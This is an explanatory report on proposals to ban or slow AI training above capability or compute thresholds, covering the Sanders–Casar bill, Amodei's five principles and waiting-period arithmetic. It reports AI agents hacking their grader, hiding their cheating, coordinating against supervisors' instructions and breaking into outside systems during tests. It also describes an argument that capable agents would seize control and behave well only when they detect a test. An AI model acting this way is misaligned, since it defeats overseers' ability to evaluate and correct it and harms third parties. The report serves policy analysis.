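# Will AI training above a capability threshold be banned? Proposals, legal powers, precedents and forecasts

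## What a ban on training above a threshold would be

A ban on training above a threshold would forbid developers to train AI models beyond a stated level of capability, or with more than a stated amount of computation, which stands in for capability. In practice it would bind the few companies that build frontier models, which are models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Much of the argument concerns AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as running code or using websites, with little supervision. The proposed laws, however, mostly name superintelligence, the usual word for AI that exceeds human ability across most domains. As far as the public record shows, no jurisdiction had a law in force in early December 2026 that banned training above a level of capability. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) described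 bills against superintelligence in both the United States and the United Kingdom that September.

### How a company makes a frontier model

A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a training run is the computation that sets or later improves them. The first and largest stage is pretraining. The company feeds a vast amount of text, code and images through the model, and at each step an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next fragment slightly better. This takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips and produces a model that contains a lot of knowledge but is of little use on its own.

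The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program or finding a figure on the web, a grader scores each attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. Much of a model's ability as an agent comes from this stage, and a company can repeat it with the same pretrained model. A rule that counts only pretraining would therefore miss what can be large gains in capability.

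The company's staff then use the model internally, including for research towards the next model. Finally, the company releases it, usually by keeping the weights and selling access. Some developers publish the weights instead, and nobody can recall them after that.

A rule can apply at any of these points. Product law mostly applies at release. A waiting period applies earlier, between training and internal use, and delays anyone from using a new model to develop more capable ones. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days in November 2026 and committed Anthropic to 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself*. Such a wait has a limited effect because research continues in the meantime with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind, as Gould and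 Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence).

A rule can apply even earlier, to the training run. A government might require a permit or a risk assessment before the run starts. Nobody knows at that point how capable the finished model will be, so the decision has to rest on a forecast or on the size of the run. Alternatively, the developer might test the model at intervals during training and stop once a test shows that it has reached the threshold. This replaces the forecast with a measurement, but by then a model at the threshold already exists.

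### Why some want the rule to apply at training

The case for restricting training rather than release rests on what can happen before a model has any customers. Someone worried only about what customers might do with the model would restrict its release instead.

Theft is the simplest example. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model without the company's filters and monitoring. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, quotes the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before its stock-market listing, in which the company told investors that it had delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to strengthen its protection against theft. An AI agent can also do damage during a test inside the company if the barriers around it fail. And a model can help to build its successor, so a stronger model may be well under way by the time the public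 sees the first. The extreme form of this is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement.

A model's weights harm no one if nobody steals or runs them, so training itself is not the harmful act. Better security, tighter containment or limits on internal use could in principle address each of these worries. Much of the disagreement is about how far to trust those defences.

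The question became urgent in 2026. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader that scored them. Anthropic's model Claude also got into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, a Turkish report. Amodei writes that similar though less severe incidents happened across the industry. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same disposition could take over much of the internet. AI was also taking a growing part in AI research. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, found in November that Anthropic's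 models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, The Straits Times reported. That finding concerns one company, and Amodei says that models cannot yet build their successors without people. He had already become convinced by September that developers must slow down, because of AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI and the attack on Hugging Face. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, had called for a pause of at least six months in 2023. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because models could not act coherently as agents and developers would have had little to study.

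### Two kinds of threshold

A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers a rule when a model reaches it or when its developer expects it to. The clearest legislative example is in the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would ban superintelligence and also systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", among them the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Somebody would have to turn these descriptions into tests. Depending on how strict it is, a test for deceiving humans might cover models already on sale or cover none for years.

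A compute threshold avoids that problem by triggering a rule at a set number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used in training. According to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*, the Sanders–Casar bill would place systems trained on more than 10^25 operations under its temporary restrictions. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need over 300 years to do that many, and ten thousand such chips would need under twelve days. A developer knows the figure before the run begins, and an inspector can estimate it from the chips used and the length of the run.

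But the number of operations is only a proxy for capability. As training methods improve, the same number produces a more capable model, so over time a fixed threshold forbids more than intended or permits models it was meant to stop, depending on which side of it the models of interest fall. That may be why the bill allows the threshold to change. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the head of a new federal department would decide what counts as "advanced" AI and could adjust the threshold as the technology advances.

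### Outright ban, moratorium, conditional limit

The Sanders–Casar bill contains two different prohibitions, and Landes complains, fairly, that people confuse them. The bill bans superintelligence outright, with no built-in end, and lifting that ban would take another act of Congress. Its halt on other advanced AI is a moratorium, or pause, which ends on a set date or when a stated condition is met. This one ends once the new department exists and has issued its safety rules.

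Under a conditional limit, a developer may train past the threshold only after showing specified safeguards. Amodei's proposals for legislation, published on 30 November 2026, include such a limit. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report, summarises it as a power to block the training or deployment of a model when its capabilities pass certain limits and its safeguards have not improved to match.

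These measures differ in who has to act before training may go on. Under an outright ban it is the legislature, under a pause like the one in the bill it is a government department, which has to finish writing its rules, and under a conditional limit it is the developer. But a pause that waits for rules that never arrive is in effect a ban, and so is a conditional limit whose safeguards nobody knows how to build. The second case is a real possibility. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) doubts that developers are just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI aligned, meaning reliably disposed to do what people intend. If he is right, a strictly enforced conditional limit on superintelligence would work as a pause of many years.

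"Pacing" is a looser term, and newspapers have sometimes reported it as if it meant a pause. The economics blog Noahpinion uses it to mean intentionally slowing the development of AI capabilities, which would include all of the above. Amodei uses it more narrowly and says it does not mean halting training. His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

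### Who could impose it

A company can choose to limit its own training. Anthropic, for instance, moved the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. A voluntary limit is the quickest route but also the weakest, because the company can lift it and outsiders may be unable to check whether it holds. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's own documents are the only source for both the original date and the postponement.

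A legislature can impose a ban by statute. Wilkins reads the Sanders–Casar bill as in effect requiring a federal permit for work on advanced AI. In late November 2026 the bill was still in committee in both chambers.

A regulator or government department can issue an order under its existing powers, without a new vote. Something close to this happened in June 2026, when the Trump administration placed export controls on Anthropic's newly released models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then shut off access to both, Techdirt reported. Governments have long used export controls, mostly for weapons and sensitive technology. The episode shows how fast an existing power can take a model out of use, but it concerned access to finished models. Whether such powers cover a training run inside a company's own data centre is a separate legal question.

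Finally, states can agree on a treaty. A treaty binds governments, which must then bind their companies, and it needs verification, a way for each party to check that the others are keeping to the limit. Draft agreements on AI tend to cap the scale of training and verify the cap by tracking chips.

One of these routes can help bring about another. The Sanders–Casar bill would have the new department work with the State Department towards international agreements to ban superintelligence. Lifland and his colleagues want AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to signal seriousness to China, and then want a deal. If the talks failed, they would want development to resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

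### What the law in force forbids instead

The European Union has the most developed set of AI prohibitions, but they apply to the release and use of AI systems rather than to training above a threshold. Article 5 of its AI Act has outlawed certain practices since 2 February 2025, including social scoring and manipulative techniques, with fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Two more prohibitions took effect on 2 December 2026, against systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The text, reproduced in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), covers "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of such a system. "Capability alone does not engage the prohibition", the Irish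 law firm William Fry comments in *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026). Training is still relevant, because a provider breaks the rule if the system's design or training makes such output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and adequate safeguards are missing. Providers of general-purpose models must also publish a summary of the content they trained on, but this duty does not limit the training itself.

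Federal AI legislation in the United States had largely stalled by the end of November, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), though the Democrats were due to take control of both chambers of Congress in January. In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the government in September to back a ban on superintelligence proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. The government replied that this was not the right approach, as *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported.

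On 4 November 2026 the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, voted 7–0 to prohibit the distribution and deployment of artificial superintelligence within city limits, but not its training. Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council 'superintelligence' ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (2026) described the ban as possibly the first by any city. Councilmember Dave Rollo, who wrote the ordinance, conceded that nobody could enforce it yet, because experts disagree about where the threshold lies. He hoped that hundreds of cities would copy it and force lawmakers at higher levels of government to act. Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, compared it to an ordinance against drugs that are "too strong". The mayor, Kerry Thomson, vetoed it on 19 November, citing the local research economy and doubts about the city's legal authority. The council had until its 2 December meeting to make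 a first attempt at an override, which needed six of nine votes, according to *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns* (Askins, 2026).

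## The case for prohibiting training above a threshold

The people who want a prohibition do not all want the same one, but most of them reason in roughly this way:

1. Nobody knows a method that would keep an AI system under human control once it is much more capable than people.
2. The danger begins before release, because a developer has to run a model in order to train and test it, and a capable model can do harm or escape at that stage.
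3. Competition prevents any one company from stopping, since a company that stops expects its rivals to carry on.
4. So the law must forbid the training itself, for every company at once.

Senator Sanders made the same argument in September 2026. He told reporters that if the heads of the AI companies admit that they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced, according to Roll Call.

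### Whether anyone could keep control

The worry about control arises because training selects for behaviour that scores well, and nobody specifies the model's aims. A model with the wrong aims can score as well as one with the right aims, as long as good behaviour serves both. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two long-standing advocates of a ban, conclude in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The case for prohibition requires much less certainty than that, only that nobody can rule the outcome out.

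Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues made a more specific argument in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in Science in April 2024. They singled out long-term planning agents, which are systems that choose the plans they expect to serve a goal best over a long period. Their main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning to collect as much reward as it can, where the reward is a score from its grader. People can withhold that reward by changing the grader or switching the agent off, so an agent capable of taking control of the grader and the people around it would expect more reward in the long run from doing so. A program that labels photographs has no comparable reason to resist interference.

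The argument also gives reason to doubt testing, which is how a developer would normally find out that something is wrong. A capable agent that recognises a test has reason to behave well, because bad behaviour would lead developers to correct it. Good behaviour therefore shows very little unless the test gives the agent a real chance of taking control, and running such a test would itself be dangerous.

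This argument assumes that the agent pursues reward itself, which trained models may not do. Reinforcement learning could instead produce a set of habits with no overall drive to protect the score. The attack on Hugging Face gave some evidence for the worry, though. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, the agents carried it out for an assignment, tried to hide their cheating and coordination, and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. That looks like a weak version of the behaviour that Cohen and his colleagues describe, but it does not show that stronger agents will behave the same way or that no training method could prevent it.

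Some people inside the companies share the worry. In a statement supporting Sanders's bill, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems team, thinks superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong. Both know the technology, but they chose to sign, so their views are weak evidence of how common the worry is among their colleagues.

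Few opponents of a ban claim to have the missing method. The dispute is mostly about how long it will take to find, and whether anyone can find it without building stronger models to study. The premise is therefore fairly accurate for 2026, but it cannot justify a permanent ban by itself, because someone might find a method.

### Why the rule would apply before release

The escapes that Sanders's office cites happened during testing. Besides the break-ins by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and by Claude, MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI's agents got into four other public services and that a Meta model hacked another company after a mistake in the test set-up gave it internet access. A rule that took effect only at release would have come too late to prevent any of these incidents.

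The objection that better containment would be enough, since engineers can fix mistakes in a test set-up, is weaker for agents than for chatbots. An agent in reinforcement learning is already acting, thousands of times over, while the algorithm adjusts its weights, so the developer has to trust the containment from early in training. By contrast, a model that only predicts text during pretraining does not act in the world, so the case for banning that stage has to rest on what the developer or a thief might do with the weights afterwards.

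### Whether competition prevents a company from stopping

Company heads have more or less conceded this. Sanders collected their remarks in the findings of an earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too. Amodei was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same.

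*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quotes 2025 promises by Meta and OpenAI to stop development if they could no longer operate safely, and a 2023 promise by Anthropic to pause if its models outran its safeguards. It accuses all three of taking no meaningful steps to keep these promises. That is harder to maintain since Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, although the delay was short and Anthropic chose its length. But competition seems to prevent the larger step of giving up a whole generation of models while rivals build it, and as far as the public record shows, no frontier developer has done that.

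Competition between countries is a problem for the advocates, though. If a company cannot stop while its rivals continue, the same reasoning suggests that a country cannot either, and a ban in the United States would bind only American developers. Representative Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement, Roll Call reported. In response, the sponsors propose making agreements against superintelligence an aim of American policy and backing that aim with export controls. The case for acting alone depends heavily on whether other countries would join.

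### From the premises to a prohibition

If the premises about control, early danger and competition all hold, they support a rule that binds every developer and applies before release. A conditional limit can also do both, so these premises alone do not show that the rule should be a prohibition.

The difficulty of testing is the reason to prohibit training rather than license it. A regulator who allows training on proof of safeguards needs some way to tell whether the safeguards work. If tests on a very capable agent are either uninformative or dangerous, the regulator cannot tell, and will in practice either refuse licences or grant them as a formality. Someone who expects tests to stay informative for the next few generations of models has no reason to support a ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence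 seriously but called for "a more measured approach" and did not endorse their ban, according to Roll Call.

### From a six-month pause to a prohibition on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its more than a thousand early signatories included Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. They called on all laboratories to pause training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. The signatories did not explain how to determine, before training a system, whether it would be more powerful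 than GPT-4.

No major laboratory paused in response, and no government imposed a moratorium. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he presented this as OpenAI's own schedule. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposed no measures. Musk launched an AI company, xAI, in July. The pause letter made a halt to training a respectable subject for discussion, but within about a year several companies had models at or above GPT-4's level.

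Cohen and his colleagues proposed prohibiting one kind of system instead of imposing a timed pause. Developers could not build long-term planning agents above a certain capability, and governments would control the resources needed to build them, chiefly large amounts of computation and powerful existing models. Officials would have to estimate in advance which resources are sufficient. The rule would not apply to most AI, which looked like a great advantage in 2024, when AI companies mostly sold chatbots. It would cost them far more now that agents are central to their business. The definition also doesn't specify how long a "long period" of planning is, so it is unclear whether the rule would cover an agent that works on a programming task for a day.

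The next large public appeal was the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research. The statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, until scientists widely agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported the work. Because the prohibition could end if these conditions were met, it is a moratorium in the sense used here, though possibly a very long one.

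Nobody has settled who would decide whether either condition had been met, which scientists would count, how much dissent a consensus could tolerate, or whether an opinion poll would be enough to show public support. Consensus would also be harder to reach than it looks, because scientists would have to agree about a system that nobody had yet built. If Cohen and his colleagues are right about testing, experiments on weaker systems would not settle the matter, and the agreement would have to come largely from theory. Without public support, the prohibition would stay in place even if the scientists were satisfied, on the ground that people are entitled to refuse a technology that would change their lives this much.

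Sanders first proposed limiting data centres. His March 2026 bill would stop the construction and upgrading of large AI data centres until Congress passed laws on several matters, including government review of AI products before release. It would also ban the export of AI chips to countries without comparable laws. Companies could continue training AI in their existing data centres.

### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act contains

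Sanders and Casar turned to training itself with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they announced on 3 September 2026. About three weeks later they introduced it as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, where it was unlikely to pass. Besides the permanent ban and the temporary pause, the bill contains a licensing system.

The permanent ban covers superintelligence, which the bill defines in two ways. According to the sponsors' release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a system qualifies if it exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains, or if it could destroy or disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the federal government. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, gives nearly the same definitions from the bill's text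 but adds that the system must be able to both plan the destruction and carry it out. The ban would therefore cover a system that was poor at most things but could plan and release a pandemic, as well as a harmless system that was better than people at most things.

This is stricter than the 2025 statement, because the ban would stay even if scientists learned to build such systems safely. Sanders's description helps explain why the ban would be permanent. Axios reported that he wrote of "an artificial mind smarter than any human" that could operate beyond human control, and few people would want to legalise such a system later. But the definition is based on performance and does not mention control, so the ban would also cover a superintelligence that people could control.

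Besides training, the ban would cover deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, and owning or funding it, according to the Hong Kong outlet HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*.

The ban also covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". HK01's list of these includes weapons design, evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement. Casar describes recursive self-improvement broadly, as AI's capacity to replace humans in developing new AI. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of superintelligence. This suggests a developer could keep a system if it trained out the precursor characteristics.

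The temporary pause would start at once. Its threshold of 10^25 operations counts integer as well as floating-point arithmetic, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, so a developer could not avoid it by switching number formats. The new department would adjust the threshold every year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations. The bill's threshold is therefore close to the limit proposed by the signatories of the 2023 letter, and the frontier models of 2026 are almost certainly above it.

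During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. Fine-tuning is a short further training run that adjusts a finished model. Models already on sale could apparently remain on sale. But unless the bill makes an exception for repairs, their developers could not retrain them to remove a newly discovered flaw, even though the bill is meant to improve safety.

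Because the pause would end only once the department had its full staff and its rules, the companies would have a reason to want the regulator running quickly. Anyone who wanted the pause to continue would have a reason to delay appointments or funding. The president would choose the secretary, and Congress would approve the budget.

After that, the bill sets a conditional limit. A company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit a plan before starting development and get final approval before public release. The department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled.

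In their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar note that the penalties follow those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Company decision-makers and outsiders who recklessly break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Employees who did not make the decisions could be banned from the industry for ten years. A company could lose its authorisation, forfeit assets and intellectual property, and be forcibly dissolved, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Neither the 2023 letter nor the 2025 statement proposed anything close to this, but a ban meant to prevent extinction probably does need penalties that a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could not treat as a business expense.

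### Whether the ban would catch models already on sale

The one-page summary from the 3 September announcement defines superintelligence more loosely than the later release. The summary's definition includes any system that shows, or that developers could easily modify to show, capabilities that "match or exceed" human ones across a broad range of domains or tasks. Matching human capabilities in this way is close to what many researchers mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower bar than superintelligence. Also on 3 September, OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, Axios reported. If it did qualify, the summary's definition covered a product that had just gone on sale, and the proposed agency would have had to supervise its destruction.

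Neither sponsor appears to have answered this objection directly, though Casar said on 23 September that the bill would not pause all AI systems. By then "match or exceed" in the definition had become "exceeds", and the broad range had become "most domains". The sponsors do not seem to have explained the change, but it removes the simplest form of the objection, because a model that only equals people no longer meets the definition. Tom's Guide also reads the bill as not automatically prohibiting existing chatbots.

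The published definitions still do not specify whether a system has to exceed the average person or the best specialist, which matters a great deal for a model that beats most people at most written tests. The precursor characteristics may be the bigger problem. AI agents have already carried out an unauthorised cyberattack on Hugging Face, and companies already use AI to develop new AI. On a literal reading, the permanent ban could therefore cover some existing models even if none of them is superintelligent.

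Some supporters want the law even though they accept that its definition is contested. Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a private petition, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy for the point that laws routinely regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent it may be too late to act. This argument is reasonable for the licensing system, where officials can interpret the rules case by case and correct their mistakes, but weaker for the criminal ban. A developer would have to judge before a training run whether the resulting system will meet the definition, and a reckless mistake could mean 20 years in prison.

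## The case for conditional limits and a slower pace

Many people who worry about losing control of AI still oppose a prohibition. They prefer a conditional limit on training and want companies to move more slowly until safeguards are ready. Dario Amodei published the most detailed version of this position on 30 November 2026, and OpenAI published a less detailed one the same day.

Amodei's version assumes that companies can change the chance that AI causes a disaster. He thinks the chance depends on how carefully a company trains a model, how well it can see what the model is doing, and whether it holds the model back when something looks wrong, so he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. If he is right, the law should regulate how companies build AI. If the chance is high and nobody knows how to lower it, it makes more sense not to build the AI at all, which is roughly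 what Sanders and Casar think about superintelligence.

### Why slow down instead of stopping

Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI's benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible.

The worry about authoritarian states counts against a pause only if they don't join it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Anthropic seemed open to something similar in June 2026. Scientific American reported that the company suggested "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or even pause development, loosely modelled on missile treaties, provided that the leading companies took part and could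 show they had slowed. Anthropic gave few specifics, and Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that it was a genuine call to slow down. The June idea and the November essay are compatible if Amodei mainly doubts that others would join a pause and keep to it. In that case, he disagrees with advocates of a pause more about whether anyone could enforce it than about whether it would be good.

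A slower pace also delays AI's benefits, so wanting them soon is only a reason to prefer a short delay to a long one.

The remaining belief is that people can build AI safely, which Mowshowitz thinks Amodei asserts without explaining. Amodei partly explained it in the September essay, where he wrote that current models are a "gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. But researchers could study today's models just as well during a pause. Anyone who prefers to continue has to think that stronger models will have problems that today's models do not show. Amodei probably does think so, since he compared doing alignment research on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. But that comparison also suggests that what researchers learn from one generation may not apply to the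 next.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, adds a more practical reason, which is that countries might halt AI progress only to resume it later from a worse position. Pacing would let them go faster when security keeps up and slower when it does not. He concedes that nobody knows what this means in practice.

### Amodei's five principles

The rules Amodei proposed in his November essay would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed, and a company that complied would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. He wants the rules to be compulsory, like those for aircraft and medicines, because a single company that breaks a voluntary promise could endanger the public.

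The five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing.

A company would have to assess the risks whenever it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. The assessment would cover the model's alignment and the company's monitoring and security, and the company would have to report serious incidents. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, make a similar case from outside the AI companies and think policymakers should oversee the writing of scientific protocols for AI experiments. OpenAI has voluntarily taken a step in this direction. Sam Altman said in September that the company now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe, before any reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a frontier model meaningfully more capable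 (The Free Press Journal, *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*).

Government agencies or licensed third parties would also test the models for biological, cybersecurity, loss-of-control and national security risks. Regulators could block a release, a training run or an internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. This already goes well beyond product regulation, because a regulator could stop a model that the company never meant to sell.

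Embedded evaluators are outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, like the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. They could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to, as Amodei put it in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Without them, a regulator would have to rely on the company's own account of what its models do in training.

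Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with many of these proposals but doubts that Anthropic will lobby for them, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

### What a waiting period would restrain

Companies have used AI in AI research for years, and Amodei does not want to forbid it. He describes a spectrum of uses. At one end, models write code that filters training data. At the other is what he calls "full" recursive self-improvement, in which no person intervenes or understands what is happening. He thinks no company should attempt this.

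Dario Amodei's proposed waiting period is meant as a middle course. In September he suggested a speed limit only as a possible subject for global talks (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). In November he included a wait of 60 to 90 days in his outline for legislation. It would apply only to a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially, according to the passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Safety work would be exempt.

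Suppose a company needs 30 days to turn each model into a better one. If it has to wait 60 days before starting each one, a generation takes 90 days, three times as long. For a company that needs 180 days, the same wait makes a generation take 240 days, only a third longer.

| Days per generation without a wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 (7 times as long) | 100 (10 times) |
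| 30 | 90 (3 times) | 120 (4 times) |
| 90 | 150 (1.7 times) | 180 (2 times) |
| 180 | 240 (1.3 times) | 270 (1.5 times) |
| 365 | 425 (1.2 times) | 455 (1.2 times) |

A wait of W days multiplies the length of a T-day cycle by 1 + W/T, a factor that grows without limit as T shrinks. No cycle can be shorter than the wait, so with a 60-day wait a company could produce at most six generations a year, however good its models became at research. The rule would therefore have little effect on a company whose staff still do most of the work, but would greatly slow one whose models design, train and test their successors within weeks.

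The example overstates the effect, because it assumes that all work stops during the wait. As Gould and Bostock point out, the company can keep using its previous model. If research goes twice as fast with the new model, 60 days of work with the old one equal 30 days with the new one, so the wait delays the company by 30 days. The 30-day cycle then takes 60 days instead of 90, and the 180-day cycle takes 210 instead of 240. If the new model is only slightly better at research, the wait causes almost no delay.

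The wording also leaves room for evasion. A company could improve its model in many small steps, none of which makes it "significantly" more capable than before. The exemption for safety work is another way around the rule, because some safety research also makes models more capable. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and a better research assistant.

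Andrew Yoon, head of research at the non-profit CivAI, thinks the proposed waits would let the industry come dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement. He told TechCrunch that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating", Common Dreams reported. The arithmetic partly supports him. If a model generation now takes 180 days and AI shortens this to 30, adding a 60-day wait would bring it to 90. The industry would still move twice as fast as it does today, compared with six times as fast without the wait.

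Amodei answers that 60 to 90 days is only the starting length. He also argues that even a limited delay keeps a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. According to The Straits Times, he said this about the 14-day wait that Anthropic adopted for itself. This addresses the fear of a runaway process better than it addresses Yoon's objection to a large acceleration of any kind.

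Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two", but the proposed law's initial wait would probably not add even one year unless the agency made it much longer or the other principles provided most of the delay. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, assumes that after six more generations of models Anthropic could no longer stop its AI. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would then add 84 days in total, and the wait in the proposed law would add 360 to 540 days. But he generously assumes that research stops during each wait and that as many as six generations remain. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would add only 126 days.

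Longer waits conflict with Amodei's worry about authoritarian states. He puts the American lead over China at rarely more than six to twelve months, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). Four waits of 90 days could use up that lead if Chinese companies did not wait too. He therefore wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off its remote access to data centres. InfoCom reports that he argues this would preserve the lead and give American companies room to be careful.

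### Blocking models whose safeguards lag behind

The fifth principle, the conditional limit itself, gives the state more power than the waiting period does, because a block could last as long as the model's safeguards lagged behind its capabilities, while a waiting period always ends. A qualified agency would set the capability thresholds. Amodei proposes no values for them, so the rule could amount to a near-ban or have almost no effect.

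Diario TI reports that he prefers this to caps on computing power. That preference fits his view that the danger depends on how a company builds its models, since a threshold tied to safeguards lets careful companies continue, while a cap restricts them as much as careless ones. It also fits his worry about recursive self-improvement, because a fixed cap doesn't account for gains from better training methods, and he most fears AI systems that improve those methods.

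However, a capability threshold is harder to check than a chip count, because it needs a test that the developer cannot game and that produces results early enough to matter. Amodei's choice makes sense only if the regulator is competent and has good access to the companies, which may be why his list includes evaluators inside them.

### OpenAI's evolving limits

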